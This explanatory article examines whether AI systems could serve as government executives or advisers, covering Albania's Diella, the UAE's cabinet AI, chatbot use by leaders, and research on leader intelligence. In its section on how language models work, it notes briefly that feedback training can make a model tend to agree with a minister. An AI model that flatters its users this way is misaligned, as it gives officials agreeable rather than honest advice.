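# Whether AI systems could perform executive and advisory roles in government

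## What do heads of government and their advisers do, and what could an AI take over?

People in executive roles, such as presidents, prime ministers, ministers and mayors, make binding decisions for a government and direct the people who carry them out. People in advisory roles, such as chief economists and the civil servants who write ministers' briefings, supply analysis, forecasts or recommendations that someone else may accept or reject. People have discussed since the 1940s whether a machine could do either job. The question has become practical now that AI systems read, write and operate software, and a few governments have already announced appointments of such systems.

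### The work of a head of government

A head of government's job can be divided into six kinds of work, which describe the working day better than the powers listed in a constitution, such as signing laws or commanding the armed forces. A prime minister sets priorities, because a government has money and parliamentary time for only some of what it promised. She makes decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to close schools in an epidemic before anyone knows how the disease spreads. She appoints and supervises people. She bargains with those who can refuse her, including legislators, coalition partners, regional governments, foreign leaders, and often her own ministers. She handles crises, and she justifies her decisions in public. Analysis makes up much of setting priorities and deciding under uncertainty, and a smaller part of the other four.

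Bargaining is a large part of the job. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist and former aide to President Harry Truman (Greenstein 2010, *Standing Neustadt on His Head*), put it at the centre of *Presidential Power*, the 1960 book that shaped how Americans study the presidency. Its most famous line is "Presidential power is the power to persuade" (quoted in Swigger 2020, *Power vs. Persuasion*). American presidents share power with other actors, so they can rarely get things done by command and have to convince others that what they want also serves those others' interests, according to a summary from Middlebury College.

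Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would learn painfully that giving orders as president was not enough: "Do this, do that, and nothing will happen." According to *How powerful is the presidency?*, an excerpt from Neustadt's book, an Eisenhower aide confirmed this in 1958, saying the president reacted with "shocked surprise" when a decision came back undone or done wrong. In Pearson's *Political Resources of the President*, Truman describes sitting "all day trying to persuade people" to do what they ought to have had the sense to do anyway.

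Neustadt doubted that a president could hand much of this to others. In a passage reproduced in adambrown.info's *Presidential Power*, he wrote that the president's position is so singular that he "can count on no one else to be perceptive for him". This limits both human and AI advisers, who can estimate what a policy will cost but are not in the president's position when he uses his influence on it.

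Later scholars have qualified Neustadt's theory. According to the same notes, Samuel Kernell argues that presidents have moved from bargaining to "going public", a more confrontational tactic. Waterman (2024), in *The initiator or responder in chief?*, points out that persuasion has become much harder since the 1960s, yet presidential power has increased. Neustadt was also describing only the US presidency, and a prime minister with a disciplined majority can achieve much more by command. Still, most government decisions need the cooperation of people who could obstruct them, so a leader usually has to win that cooperation as well as find the right answer.

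In the 1960s Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, attended a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how the computer would affect the manager. He recalls in the chapter *The Manager's Job* that the participants "talked in circles" for two days. He decided that they lacked a description of what managers do. The standard account dated from 1916, when the French industrialist Henri Fayol reduced management to planning, organising, commanding, coordinating and controlling. So Mintzberg timed the work of five chief executives for a week. They ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology company and a maker of consumer goods.

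Mintzberg found little that looked like Fayol's list. The executives he studied spent a median of nine minutes on any one issue and preferred talking to writing, according to Thinkers50's *The Nature of Managerial Work*. The University of Houston's *The Modern Manager* reports that only a tenth of their activities lasted more than an hour. OpenStax's *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?* cites a similar finding by Rosemary Stewart. The managers she studied worked for half an hour without interruption only nine times in four weeks.

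Five executives are a small sample, and none of them ran a country, though the wider research Mintzberg drew on did include presidents of nations. He later spent a day with each of 29 managers, nine of them in government. One was Norman Inkster, head of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who watched clips of the previous night's television news to head off embarrassing questions to his minister in Parliament. Mintzberg explains in *Managing* (2009) that specialists take whatever work an organisation can program, which leaves managers with "much of the messy stuff". Managers' knowledge is largely tacit. They pick it up on the job, and it often doesn't transfer to their next job.

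An AI system that learns from documents learns mainly about the executive work that people wrote down, whereas Mintzberg's managers did their work by talking. But some of the fragmentation he recorded arises because a single chief executive can hold only one conversation at a time, while software can hold many at once and does not tire.

### How language models and AI agents work

Most of the AI systems now under discussion are language models. Developers train a language model to predict text, then use human or automated feedback to adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions.

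Training starts from a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The network receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A training program then checks which word came next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. The program shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a large share of the text people have published. The network learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument. It also learns common errors and slants, because predicting human text well includes predicting those.

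The resulting model continues text but does not reliably help anyone, so developers train it further using feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. When a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, the check supplies the score. When a minister asks about a hospital, the model's answer depends on its training text, what the feedback rewarded, and the instructions and documents it is given, because nobody writes a rule for that case. If the people marking answers tended to prefer those that agreed with the user, the model will tend to agree with the minister.

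An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using software tools and observing the results. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet and an email account. The model outputs a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. An agent can therefore send a letter as well as draft it. Advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent's command takes effect immediately unless its designers require a person to approve it.

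### Four degrees of involvement

An AI system can take part in government as a drafting tool, an adviser, a decision-maker with delegated authority or an executive. Suppose a health minister must decide whether to close a small district hospital.

Officials can use a language model as a drafting tool, giving it several hundred consultation responses and getting back a summary, a first version of the briefing and a draft letter to the staff. The officials still do the analysis, and the minister still decides. The tool has a modest effect because its summary influences which objections the minister sees. For example, if the summary omits an ambulance crew's point about a mountain road in winter, she may never hear of it.

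As an adviser, the system estimates extra travel times, likely deaths and savings, compares closure with keeping only the emergency department, and recommends one course. The minister may refuse, but the recommendation already includes a judgment about how to weigh minutes in an ambulance against money for other patients, which she or her officials would otherwise have had to make. Her freedom to disagree matters only as far as she can check the recommendation, and an adviser whose recommendations nobody examines is close to being the decision-maker. If her day resembles those that Mintzberg timed, she has about nine minutes to check.

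An official delegates decisions when she hands a defined class of them to a system within set limits. The minister might let the system decide whether to close any hospital below a certain size, provided that no patient ends up more than forty minutes from emergency care. Its decision stands unless someone appeals. The minister chooses the class of hospitals, the limit and the measure of success, but no longer decides whether a particular hospital closes. An unusual case, such as one where a bridge opening next year will halve the journey, is decided well only if her rule allows for it or the system passes it back to a person.

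An AI executive would decide whether to save money on hospitals at all, rather than on roads or pensions. It would order the department to act, pick the people in charge and answer for the result in public. It would also face Neustadt's problem, because doctors may refuse to transfer, a court may suspend the order, and a legislator whose vote the government needs to pass the budget may want the hospital back. A human minister can trade favours, make promises that others believe because her career depends on keeping them, or take the blame and resign. It is unclear what an AI system would offer instead.

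The travel-time calculation could be identical in all four arrangements. What differs is who can stop the closure, and at what point.

### Early forecasts of government by machine

The idea of a machine that governs is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a science of control and communication. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any real computers existed when Dubarle wrote. Dubarle imagined a "governing machine" that would collect data on production and markets, use average human psychology to work out how a situation would probably develop, and find the most favourable decision. He based this on game theory,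 with the state as the best-informed player in every contest, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation.

In the text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he also said it might fail because the rules of human affairs change as people react to each result. He cited the Gallup poll's recent failure to predict Truman's election. He argued that predictions would be stable only if most people were too unaware to react or were willing to defer to a few privileged players. He thought that would lead to a world "worse than hell for every clear mind".

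Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw a different danger. He thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, and worried instead that some people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as narrow as a machine's. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He warned that a machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, while one that can learn may not decide as people would have, and whoever hands it a choice remains responsible for that choice. His remark about crudeness described the hardware of around 1950 and is now out of date. His warning about learning machines applies better to language models than to anything he could have built.

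In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Herbert Simon forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" they would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon was a pioneer of AI who shared the 1975 Turing prize with Allen Newell, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. Managers were still in place when his deadline passed in 1985. But he had added that the forecast "says nothing of how we shall use them", and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks this part of the essay has lasted well. Simon gave the example of a computer that is a hundred times faster than an executive at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. Even though the computer is faster at both, it should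 make the investment decisions and leave the grievances to the executive.

In government, that would leave the persuading to people. The argument assumes, however, that computing time is scarce, so that an hour spent on grievances is an hour lost to investments. A cheap program that runs in many copies hardly faces that choice. Mintzberg's objection to Simon was different, and he dates his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to his 1977 review of *The New Science of Management Decision*. If managers cannot state what they know, programmers cannot write it into rules. Language models weaken this objection because they learn from examples and need no stated rules, but they don't remove it, because the examples must have been recorded.

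### Three separate questions

The popular case for AI leaders tends to combine several claims, and van der Wal lists the main ones in *Could robots do better than our current leaders?* (2018): a machine would analyse more data than a human leader, never tire, be free of narcissism and be less open to corruption.

Giving this work to an AI raises three separate questions. The first is whether it could do the work. Researchers can test this for each of the six kinds of work above, and a system that forecasts well may negotiate badly. The second is whether it would do the work without human faults, which requires comparing it with people. A system with no vanity of its own may still have learned the prejudices in its training text, and it could govern competently while repeating familiar human mistakes. The third is whether anyone should allow it to govern. This is a question of legitimacy,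 or the right to rule, which a ruler can lack despite governing well.

Van der Wal's own objections are of different kinds. He doubts machine learning's ability to cope where information is "imperfect, contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden". He worries that a biased programmer will pass that bias on to the system. He also holds that human leaders are, at least in democracies, the most justified actors to protect society from the harms of automation. He was writing in 2018, before language models could draft a usable briefing, so his doubt about ability needs checking against newer systems. His claim about who is justified in governing does not depend on how well those systems perform.

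## Where has AI been given a role in a cabinet or beside a leader?

Several governments have a minister for artificial intelligence, a human politician who makes policy about AI. The United Arab Emirates appointed Omar Al Olama to such a post in 2017, and Canada appointed Evan Solomon in 2025. Far fewer governments and candidates have offered a role to an AI system itself. Albania has gone furthest, at least in its announcements.

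### Albania's Diella: the announcement and the law

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with help from Microsoft and launched it in January 2025. It helped people navigate the site and access about a million digital documents, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025).

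On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama told an assembly of his Socialist Party that Diella would join his new cabinet and take charge of public tenders, the competitions by which a state chooses its suppliers. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) describes the job as managing and awarding all public contracts. Rama said that tenders had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers" and would be "100% free of corruption". In the terms used above, he was announcing a very large delegated decision. Public procurement came to between 7% and 16.5% of Albania's GDP in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report*.

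Rama had reasons to choose tenders as the AI's task. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU keeps naming corruption as an obstacle. An AI also has no relatives to favour, and El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that Rama likes to call Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone.

Diella's appointment had a weak legal basis from the start because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) says observers therefore treated the appointment as symbolic. President Bajram Begaj issued a decree authorising Rama to create a virtual AI ministry, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), but did not appoint Diella to any post. When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the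 role a ministerial post. Analysts told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Courthouse News, that the prime minister had authority for Diella's "creation and functioning". On that reading, Diella is a tool that Rama operates, with no powers of its own.

Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September 2025. The government played a pre-recorded video in which the avatar, in traditional dress, promised decisions free of prejudice, favouritism and nepotism. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

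Diella's official title is minister of state for artificial intelligence. It has no ministry building, staff or budget, and the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in Uruguay's El País. The opposition Democratic Party took the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court, arguing that an algorithm in the cabinet undermines the constitution's rules on the structure of government and the separation of powers, according to Startmag's *Why Diella the virtual minister of Albania created with AI ended up*. Opposition politicians have also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

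### Who decides an Albanian tender

Within weeks of the announcement, the government described a much smaller role. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) lists four tasks planned for Diella: helping draft the terms of reference, specifying which firms are eligible, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review the output at each stage before it became official, and the system would keep a record so that an auditor could trace how each decision was made.

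The four tasks do not include choosing the winner, but the earlier ones can determine who wins. An official who wants a friend's company to get a contract for hospital scanners can write a specification that only the friend's scanner meets. An honest committee will then pick that scanner without anyone tampering with the scores. A system that drafted neutral specifications could therefore prevent this form of corruption, provided that the official could not steer the draft through his instructions or his review.

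Rama has since described the division of labour in several ways. The Spanish newspaper El País quotes him as saying that he was delegating only the fast processing of data, not the responsibility to govern or the final decisions. At an event described in Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, he said that the government was putting the entire procurement process "into the hands of artificial intelligence", with very little human involvement. He also said that the system would be auditable at every step and that the relevant committees would always make the final decision. These statements are compatible, but the committees will have real control over decisions only if they check the files they receive.

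In November 2026 Rama moved further from the original idea. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen. He expected a phase when losing bidders would want to check every page, and said they could because the process would be "manually auditable".

### Whether tenders have changed

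There is no good evidence that Diella had awarded any tender, or changed the outcome of one, by mid-November 2026. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) explains that Parliament amended the procurement law in 2024, before Diella existed, to permit AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, handle part of the complaints process and monitor contracts. The amendments don't specify how the state will monitor an AI system or which institution would be liable if it went wrong. Brojka, whose policy paper appeared in May 2026, also understood from public information and her own enquiries that AKSHI would buy a different system for procurement, in which case the software that handles tenders would have little in common with the "minister" except its name.

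In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) that the project was "still in development". Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to an EFE article in Uruguay's El País about the BIRN report.

Two months later, the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) still presented procurement run entirely through AI as an aim of the government. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that on 17 November, at the launch of a centralised purchasing model, Rama announced that a second system, Gjoni, would "soon" join Diella. The new model is to use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, and Diella is to manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather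 paperwork for every bid. That would save firms time, but it is a much more modest job than awarding the contracts. Diella's avatar presented the reform in a video message, described in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

Albanian procurement has improved in some respects, but the improvements are hard to attribute to Diella. Open Government Partnership found moderate early results from the government's 2023–2025 action plan, which upgraded the electronic procurement system and moved complaints online. It also found that the reforms did not cover drafting specifications or evaluating bids. Corrupt officials have the most opportunity at those stages, and the case for Diella is strongest there. Rama has cited a monitoring report that ranks Albania first in the Western Balkans for procurement, but he credited the progress to the procurement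 agency, the procurement commission and international partners.

Brojka considers the anti-corruption claim unsubstantiated because the government has not defined the problem that AI is meant to solve. She also warns that a system trained on past tenders, including ones won corruptly, may learn to prefer the same firms, and its recommendations would then help to legitimise the old pattern. To prevent this, officials would have to know which tenders were suspect and remove them before training.

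### The investigation into Diella's developer

Albania's special prosecutors are investigating AKSHI over tenders. By February 2026 they had placed its director and her deputy under house arrest, according to the Spanish newspaper El País. The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against the agency's tenders. IntelliNews, relaying an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not yet indicted anyone, so no court had tested the allegations. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

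The contracts under suspicion do not include the development of Diella, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform for wrongdoing. The case still bears on Rama's argument that software has no friends and accepts no coffees, because the AKSHI staff who maintain the software can do both. If the allegations are true, the agency that Rama chose to make tenders incorruptible had been selling its own tenders. Moving a decision from a ministry's tender committee to a program gives new influence to the people who write the program's instructions, choose its data and can read or alter its records.

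### Assistants for 83 members of parliament

In October 2025 Rama told an audience in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of the 140-seat parliament. According to McCarthy Tétrault, each assistant is to record parliamentary sessions, brief its member on missed proceedings, suggest responses during debates and supply knowledge of EU law. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026.

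The plan to give an AI assistant to each of the governing party's 83 members of parliament drew more jokes than Diella's appointment but would be easier to carry out. Language models already summarise transcripts and draft replies, and no constitutional provision stops a politician from using one. The plan raises a question of fairness, because only the governing party's members would have an assistant. If all 83 get their suggested replies from a single system maintained by a government agency, they may also start to argue alike.

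### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares much of the cabinet's business, and the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said the system would support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice.

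The legal question is simpler here than in Albania, because an adviser does not need to be a citizen or swear an oath. On paper, the role is clearly advisory, since the announcement did not mention a vote and the cabinet's secretary-general has said that authority stays with humans.

The UAE government does not appear to have released any advice the system has given, any case in which ministers accepted or rejected that advice, or any test of its accuracy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system influences decisions, repeats what officials have already written, or is mostly unused. In Albania, opposition politicians, prosecutors and investigative journalists established most of what the public knows about Diella. The UAE has no opposition parties, and its Federal National Council can only advise, so the lack of published information is weak evidence of whether the system influences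 decisions.

In 2026 the UAE added a plan for AI agents to carry out half of government operations. This could bring far more change than the seat in cabinet, depending on what counts as an operation. If the agents mostly renew licences and answer routine enquiries, they will be doing clerical work within fixed rules. If they also refuse benefits or choose inspection targets, officials will have delegated decisions people may want to contest, and the secretary-general's assurance will be harder to keep.

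### Chatbots and honorary advisers

A leader can take advice from an AI system without announcing it. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and LeChat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, for second opinions. He asked, for example, what others had done or whether the government should think the complete opposite.

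Kristersson used the chatbots as advisers and made the decisions himself, but critics reacted as though he had handed over part of his office. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that he might become overconfident in the systems and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into them. The chatbots had no official status and needed none, since a prime minister may consult whomever he likes.

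Kristersson's case may be the most representative, because any minister with a phone can consult a chatbot. It is also the hardest to study, because a private conversation with a chatbot may leave no official record, while a civil servant's briefing normally goes into a file that a later inquiry can read. The public learned that Kristersson used a chatbot only because he mentioned it in an interview.

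On 1 March 2023, Romanian Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced "Ion" at a cabinet meeting as his new honorary adviser. Ion was a mirror-like screen with a synthetic voice. Romanian researchers had built it to gather opinions that citizens posted on social media or sent through a website, and to show the government which concerns were most common. Ciucă presented it as the world's first government AI adviser.

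Despite the title, Ion's announced task was closer to a drafting tool's. It was to summarise what people said, and ministers would decide what to do about it. As in the hospital example, such a summary can leave people out, in this case those who do not post online. Ciucă left office in June 2023, and no Romanian policy appears to have been traced to Ion's summaries.

### Candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton

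Two candidates offered voters an AI system in 2024. One was Victor Miller, a library worker who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the city's decisions. He built it on OpenAI's technology and named it VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Under his plan, Miller would attend the meetings and sign the papers, while VIC would read the documents and decide how to act on them.

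This is the only case here in which anyone proposed giving AI a full executive role. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote, could stand for office. Local officials resolved this by putting Miller's own name on the ballot, so he was legally the candidate, though he had said he would follow the chatbot's advice. OpenAI also cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, which showed that a private company in another state could have shut off the system meant to make the mayor's decisions. Miller received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3% of those cast.

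In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" in the July 2024 general election. Under his plan, an avatar would talk with thousands of constituents at once and turn their views into draft policies. A panel of local volunteers would score the drafts, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament for whatever the panel approved. Legally, the seat would have been his, and nothing could have forced him to keep the promise. He finished last with 179 votes.

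An MP without a ministerial post is not part of the executive, so Endacott's proposal was more about how a legislator hears from voters than about how a machine might govern. Both election results are also poor evidence of what the public thinks of AI in office, because the two men were little-known outsiders with small campaigns, and such candidates usually lose whether or not they use a chatbot.

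### The cases side by side

The table places each case on the four degrees of involvement, first by what its backers announced and then by what can be documented.

| Case | Degree announced | Degree documented | Legal status | Who takes the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diella, Albania (2025) | Delegated decisions on all public tenders | None in tenders by November 2026; assistant on the public portal | Title of minister; opposition contests it in the Constitutional Court | Procurement committees |
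| 83 assistants, Albania (due end of 2026) | Drafting tool and adviser | None yet | No office | Each member of parliament |
| National AI System, UAE (2026) | Adviser | Adviser in title; no advice apparently published | Advisory member of cabinet and federal boards | Ministers and board members |
| AI agents, UAE (2026 plan) | Drafting tool or delegated decisions, depending on the operation | None yet | No office | People, according to the cabinet secretary-general |
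| Chatbots, Sweden (2025) | Adviser | Adviser, by the prime minister's own account | None | Prime minister |
| Ion, Romania (2023) | Adviser | Drafting tool at most | Honorary adviser | Prime minister and cabinet |
| VIC, Cheyenne (2024) | Executive | None; candidate lost | None; Miller was the candidate | Miller in law, VIC by his promise |
| AI Steve, Brighton (2024) | Drafting tool for a legislator | None; candidate lost | None; Endacott was the candidate | Endacott in law, a volunteer panel by his promise |

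## Do more intelligent leaders govern better?

Few of the systems described above have governed, so their records can't show whether a very capable machine would govern well. Human leaders offer indirect evidence. For more than a century, psychologists have compared leaders' intelligence with their performance. They usually find that intelligence helps, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how they measure both.

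### Leaders in general

People who are good at one kind of mental task, such as completing a number series, tend to be good at others, such as defining words. Psychologists infer from this an ability they call general intelligence, which IQ tests estimate. The average score on most modern tests is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources and estimated a correlation of .27 between intelligence and leadership. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, here about 7%. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders will be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

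The .27 includes a correction for range restriction. Organisations seldom put people with very low scores in charge of others, so the leaders in a study differ less in intelligence than people in general do, and a narrow spread makes any relation look weaker. The usual correction is

*r*(corrected) = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *u* is the spread of scores in the whole population divided by the spread among the people studied. Before correcting for range restriction, Judge and colleagues had a figure of .21. On this formula, getting from .21 to .27 takes a *u* of about 1.3. The corrected figure estimates how well intelligence would predict leadership if anybody might become a leader. A party choosing between two experienced ministers has a much narrower field, and for that choice .21 is the better guide.

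Judge and colleagues also found stronger correlations when other people judged a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a written test. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, cite a correlation of only .17 between tested intelligence and perceived leadership from the same analysis, or about 3% of the variation. Observers may notice useful qualities that a test misses, such as a habit of asking good questions, but they may also assume that a successful leader must be clever. The difference between judged and tested intelligence matters for heads of government because nearly all the research on their intelligence relies on other people's judgement.

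### Estimating the intelligence of presidents

Few if any American presidents have a certified IQ score, and most died before the tests existed. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, has worked from biographies instead. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (2018) reviews three decades of results. His team copied personality descriptions of 39 presidents, from George Washington to Ronald Reagan, and removed all identifying details. Separate raters then marked which of 300 adjectives fitted each anonymous profile, and Simonton used the 110 adjectives on which they agreed well enough.

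Simonton (1986) then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score. If the presidents whom raters call curious are nearly always the ones they call inventive, the two words probably reflect one trait. The analysis in *Presidential personality* yielded 14 traits, which he gave names such as Machiavellianism, Forcefulness, Tidiness and Intellectual Brilliance.

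Each adjective has a loading, which measures how strongly it goes with the trait. "Wide interests" had the highest loading on Intellectual Brilliance, at .85, followed by "artistic" (.84), "inventive" (.76) and "curious" (.74). "Intelligent" came fifth at .64, and "dull" had a negative loading, −.71. The trait is therefore much broader than IQ. It includes wisdom and idealism but not practicality, and historians tended to rate presidents who scored high on Intellectual Brilliance as less practical.

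For a measure closer to IQ, he used Catharine Cox's 1926 estimates for 301 eminent people from the past. Cox recorded what each person had achieved in childhood and youth and at what age, and her raters compared those ages with the ages at which people usually do such things. She used the old definition of IQ, which is 100 × mental age ÷ actual age, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old would score 150. She estimated IQ separately for childhood and for early adulthood up to age 26, each with and without a correction for unreliable records. Only eight of her 301 subjects had been president, and none had served later than Ulysses Grant.

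*Assessing the U.S. presidents using the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (Rubenzer, Faschingbauer and Ones, 2000) used another measure, a standard personality questionnaire that expert biographers of each president filled in on his behalf. One of its scales measures openness to experience, meaning receptiveness to new ideas, art, feelings and values. In the general population, more open people tend to be more intelligent. By 2004 the project had openness scores for 32 presidents.

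Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, combined these measures and estimated the missing scores for all 42 men who had been president by then. He used expectation-maximisation, which starts from provisional values for the missing scores and calculates averages and correlations. It then uses these to predict each missing score from the president's known scores, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The method can work because the correlations between the measures are high where they overlap, ranging from .69 to .94.

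A computer filled in all the IQ estimates for 34 of the 42 presidents. James Garfield and Chester Arthur received identical figures, ranging from 129 to 152 across the four versions, because both had a brilliance score of 0.9 and the computer had no other data that distinguished them. It estimated the relationship between brilliance and IQ from only Cox's eight presidents, among whom the two measures correlated at between .70 and .82, depending on the version of the IQ estimate. With so few cases, a correlation of .70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to .94.

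Simonton's estimates for George W. Bush rest on a single openness score of 0 out of 100, because Bush had no brilliance score or Cox estimate. His biographers had not returned their questionnaires, so the researchers had read biographies and done most of the rating themselves. From the openness score, Simonton derived IQ estimates between 111 and 139 and a brilliance score of −0.7. He multiplied −0.7 by the correlation between brilliance and greatness and predicted that Bush would rank 26th of 42, a conclusion he called tentative.

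### Kings and presidents compared with their reputations

Before he rated the personalities of presidents, Simonton had tried a similar approach on 342 European monarchs. Their rated intelligence correlated with their rated leadership at .67, accounting for about 45% of the variation in leadership ratings, far above the figure for leaders in general. Simonton himself notes that the raters knew whom they were rating, which weakens the result. Someone who knows that Frederick the Great won his wars will find it hard to judge his intelligence separately from his victories. Intelligence correlated at only .13 with the number of notable events in a reign, a count that depended much less on what raters thought of the monarch. An eventful reign is not necessarily a good one, so this doesn't show that intelligence was useless to monarchs.

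Studies of presidents measure performance by expert opinion. American historians and political scientists have ranked presidents since 1948, and their rankings agree closely. Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Franklin Roosevelt are near the top of almost every list, and Warren Harding is near the bottom. When Simonton averaged 12 sets of ratings, the combined score had a reliability of .99, where 1 would mean no random error.

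Intellectual Brilliance correlated at .56 with experts' ratings of presidential greatness, both in a 1983 survey of 846 experts and in the 12-part average. None of the other 13 traits was associated with greatness, though they can matter in particular situations. For example, inflexibility in using the veto helps a president only when he has strong support among voters and legislators. Openness correlated with greatness at .34, and the four versions of IQ at between .31 and .35.

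The figures for IQ are fairly close to the .27 for leaders in general, which suggests that Intellectual Brilliance predicts reputation better because it includes more than intelligence. John Quincy Adams has the highest estimated IQ of any president, between 165 and 175, but experts usually rate him only slightly above average. Thomas Jefferson's estimated IQ is lower, at 145 to 160, but he has the highest brilliance score, and experts usually put him in the top four. In an article for the History News Network, researchers who surveyed 120 presidential biographers also report that brighter presidents generally did better. They name as exceptions Andrew Jackson and Harry Truman, who rated low for intellect but performed well.

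Presidents also differ in their circumstances, so Simonton tested whether brilliance still mattered after accounting for them, using an equation that predicts a president's greatness rating from six factors. The weights below come from Simonton's *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents*. Each weight is the change in rated greatness, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that factor when the other five stay the same.

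| Predictor | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years in office | .36 | .35 | .55 |
| Years as a wartime president | .35 | .38 | .24 |
| Scandal in the administration | −.40 | −.53 | −.35 |
| Assassination | .20 | .21 | .24 |
| War hero before taking office | .33 | .34 | .18 |
| Intellectual Brilliance | .26 | .16 | .29 |
| Variation explained | 82% | 83% | 77% |

The 1986 equation explains 82% of the variation in the experts' ratings, or 77% without Intellectual Brilliance. Someone who knew nothing about a president's mind could therefore predict his rating almost as well from how long he served, whether the country was at war, whether he was assassinated, whether there was a scandal, and one other fact of that kind. Simonton considers the five-point difference "not trivial", and it measures only what brilliance adds to the other predictors. If clever presidents also tend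 to avoid scandals, for instance, some of the benefit of their intelligence is counted under scandal.

### Problems with the ratings

The most serious doubt about these results concerns hindsight. Biographers know how a presidency turned out, and a biographer who admires the outcome may describe the president as wise or insightful. Removing the president's name from the profile leaves those descriptions in place. The raters may therefore have been picking up the historians' own judgments, in which case we would expect their ratings to correlate with the historians' rankings.

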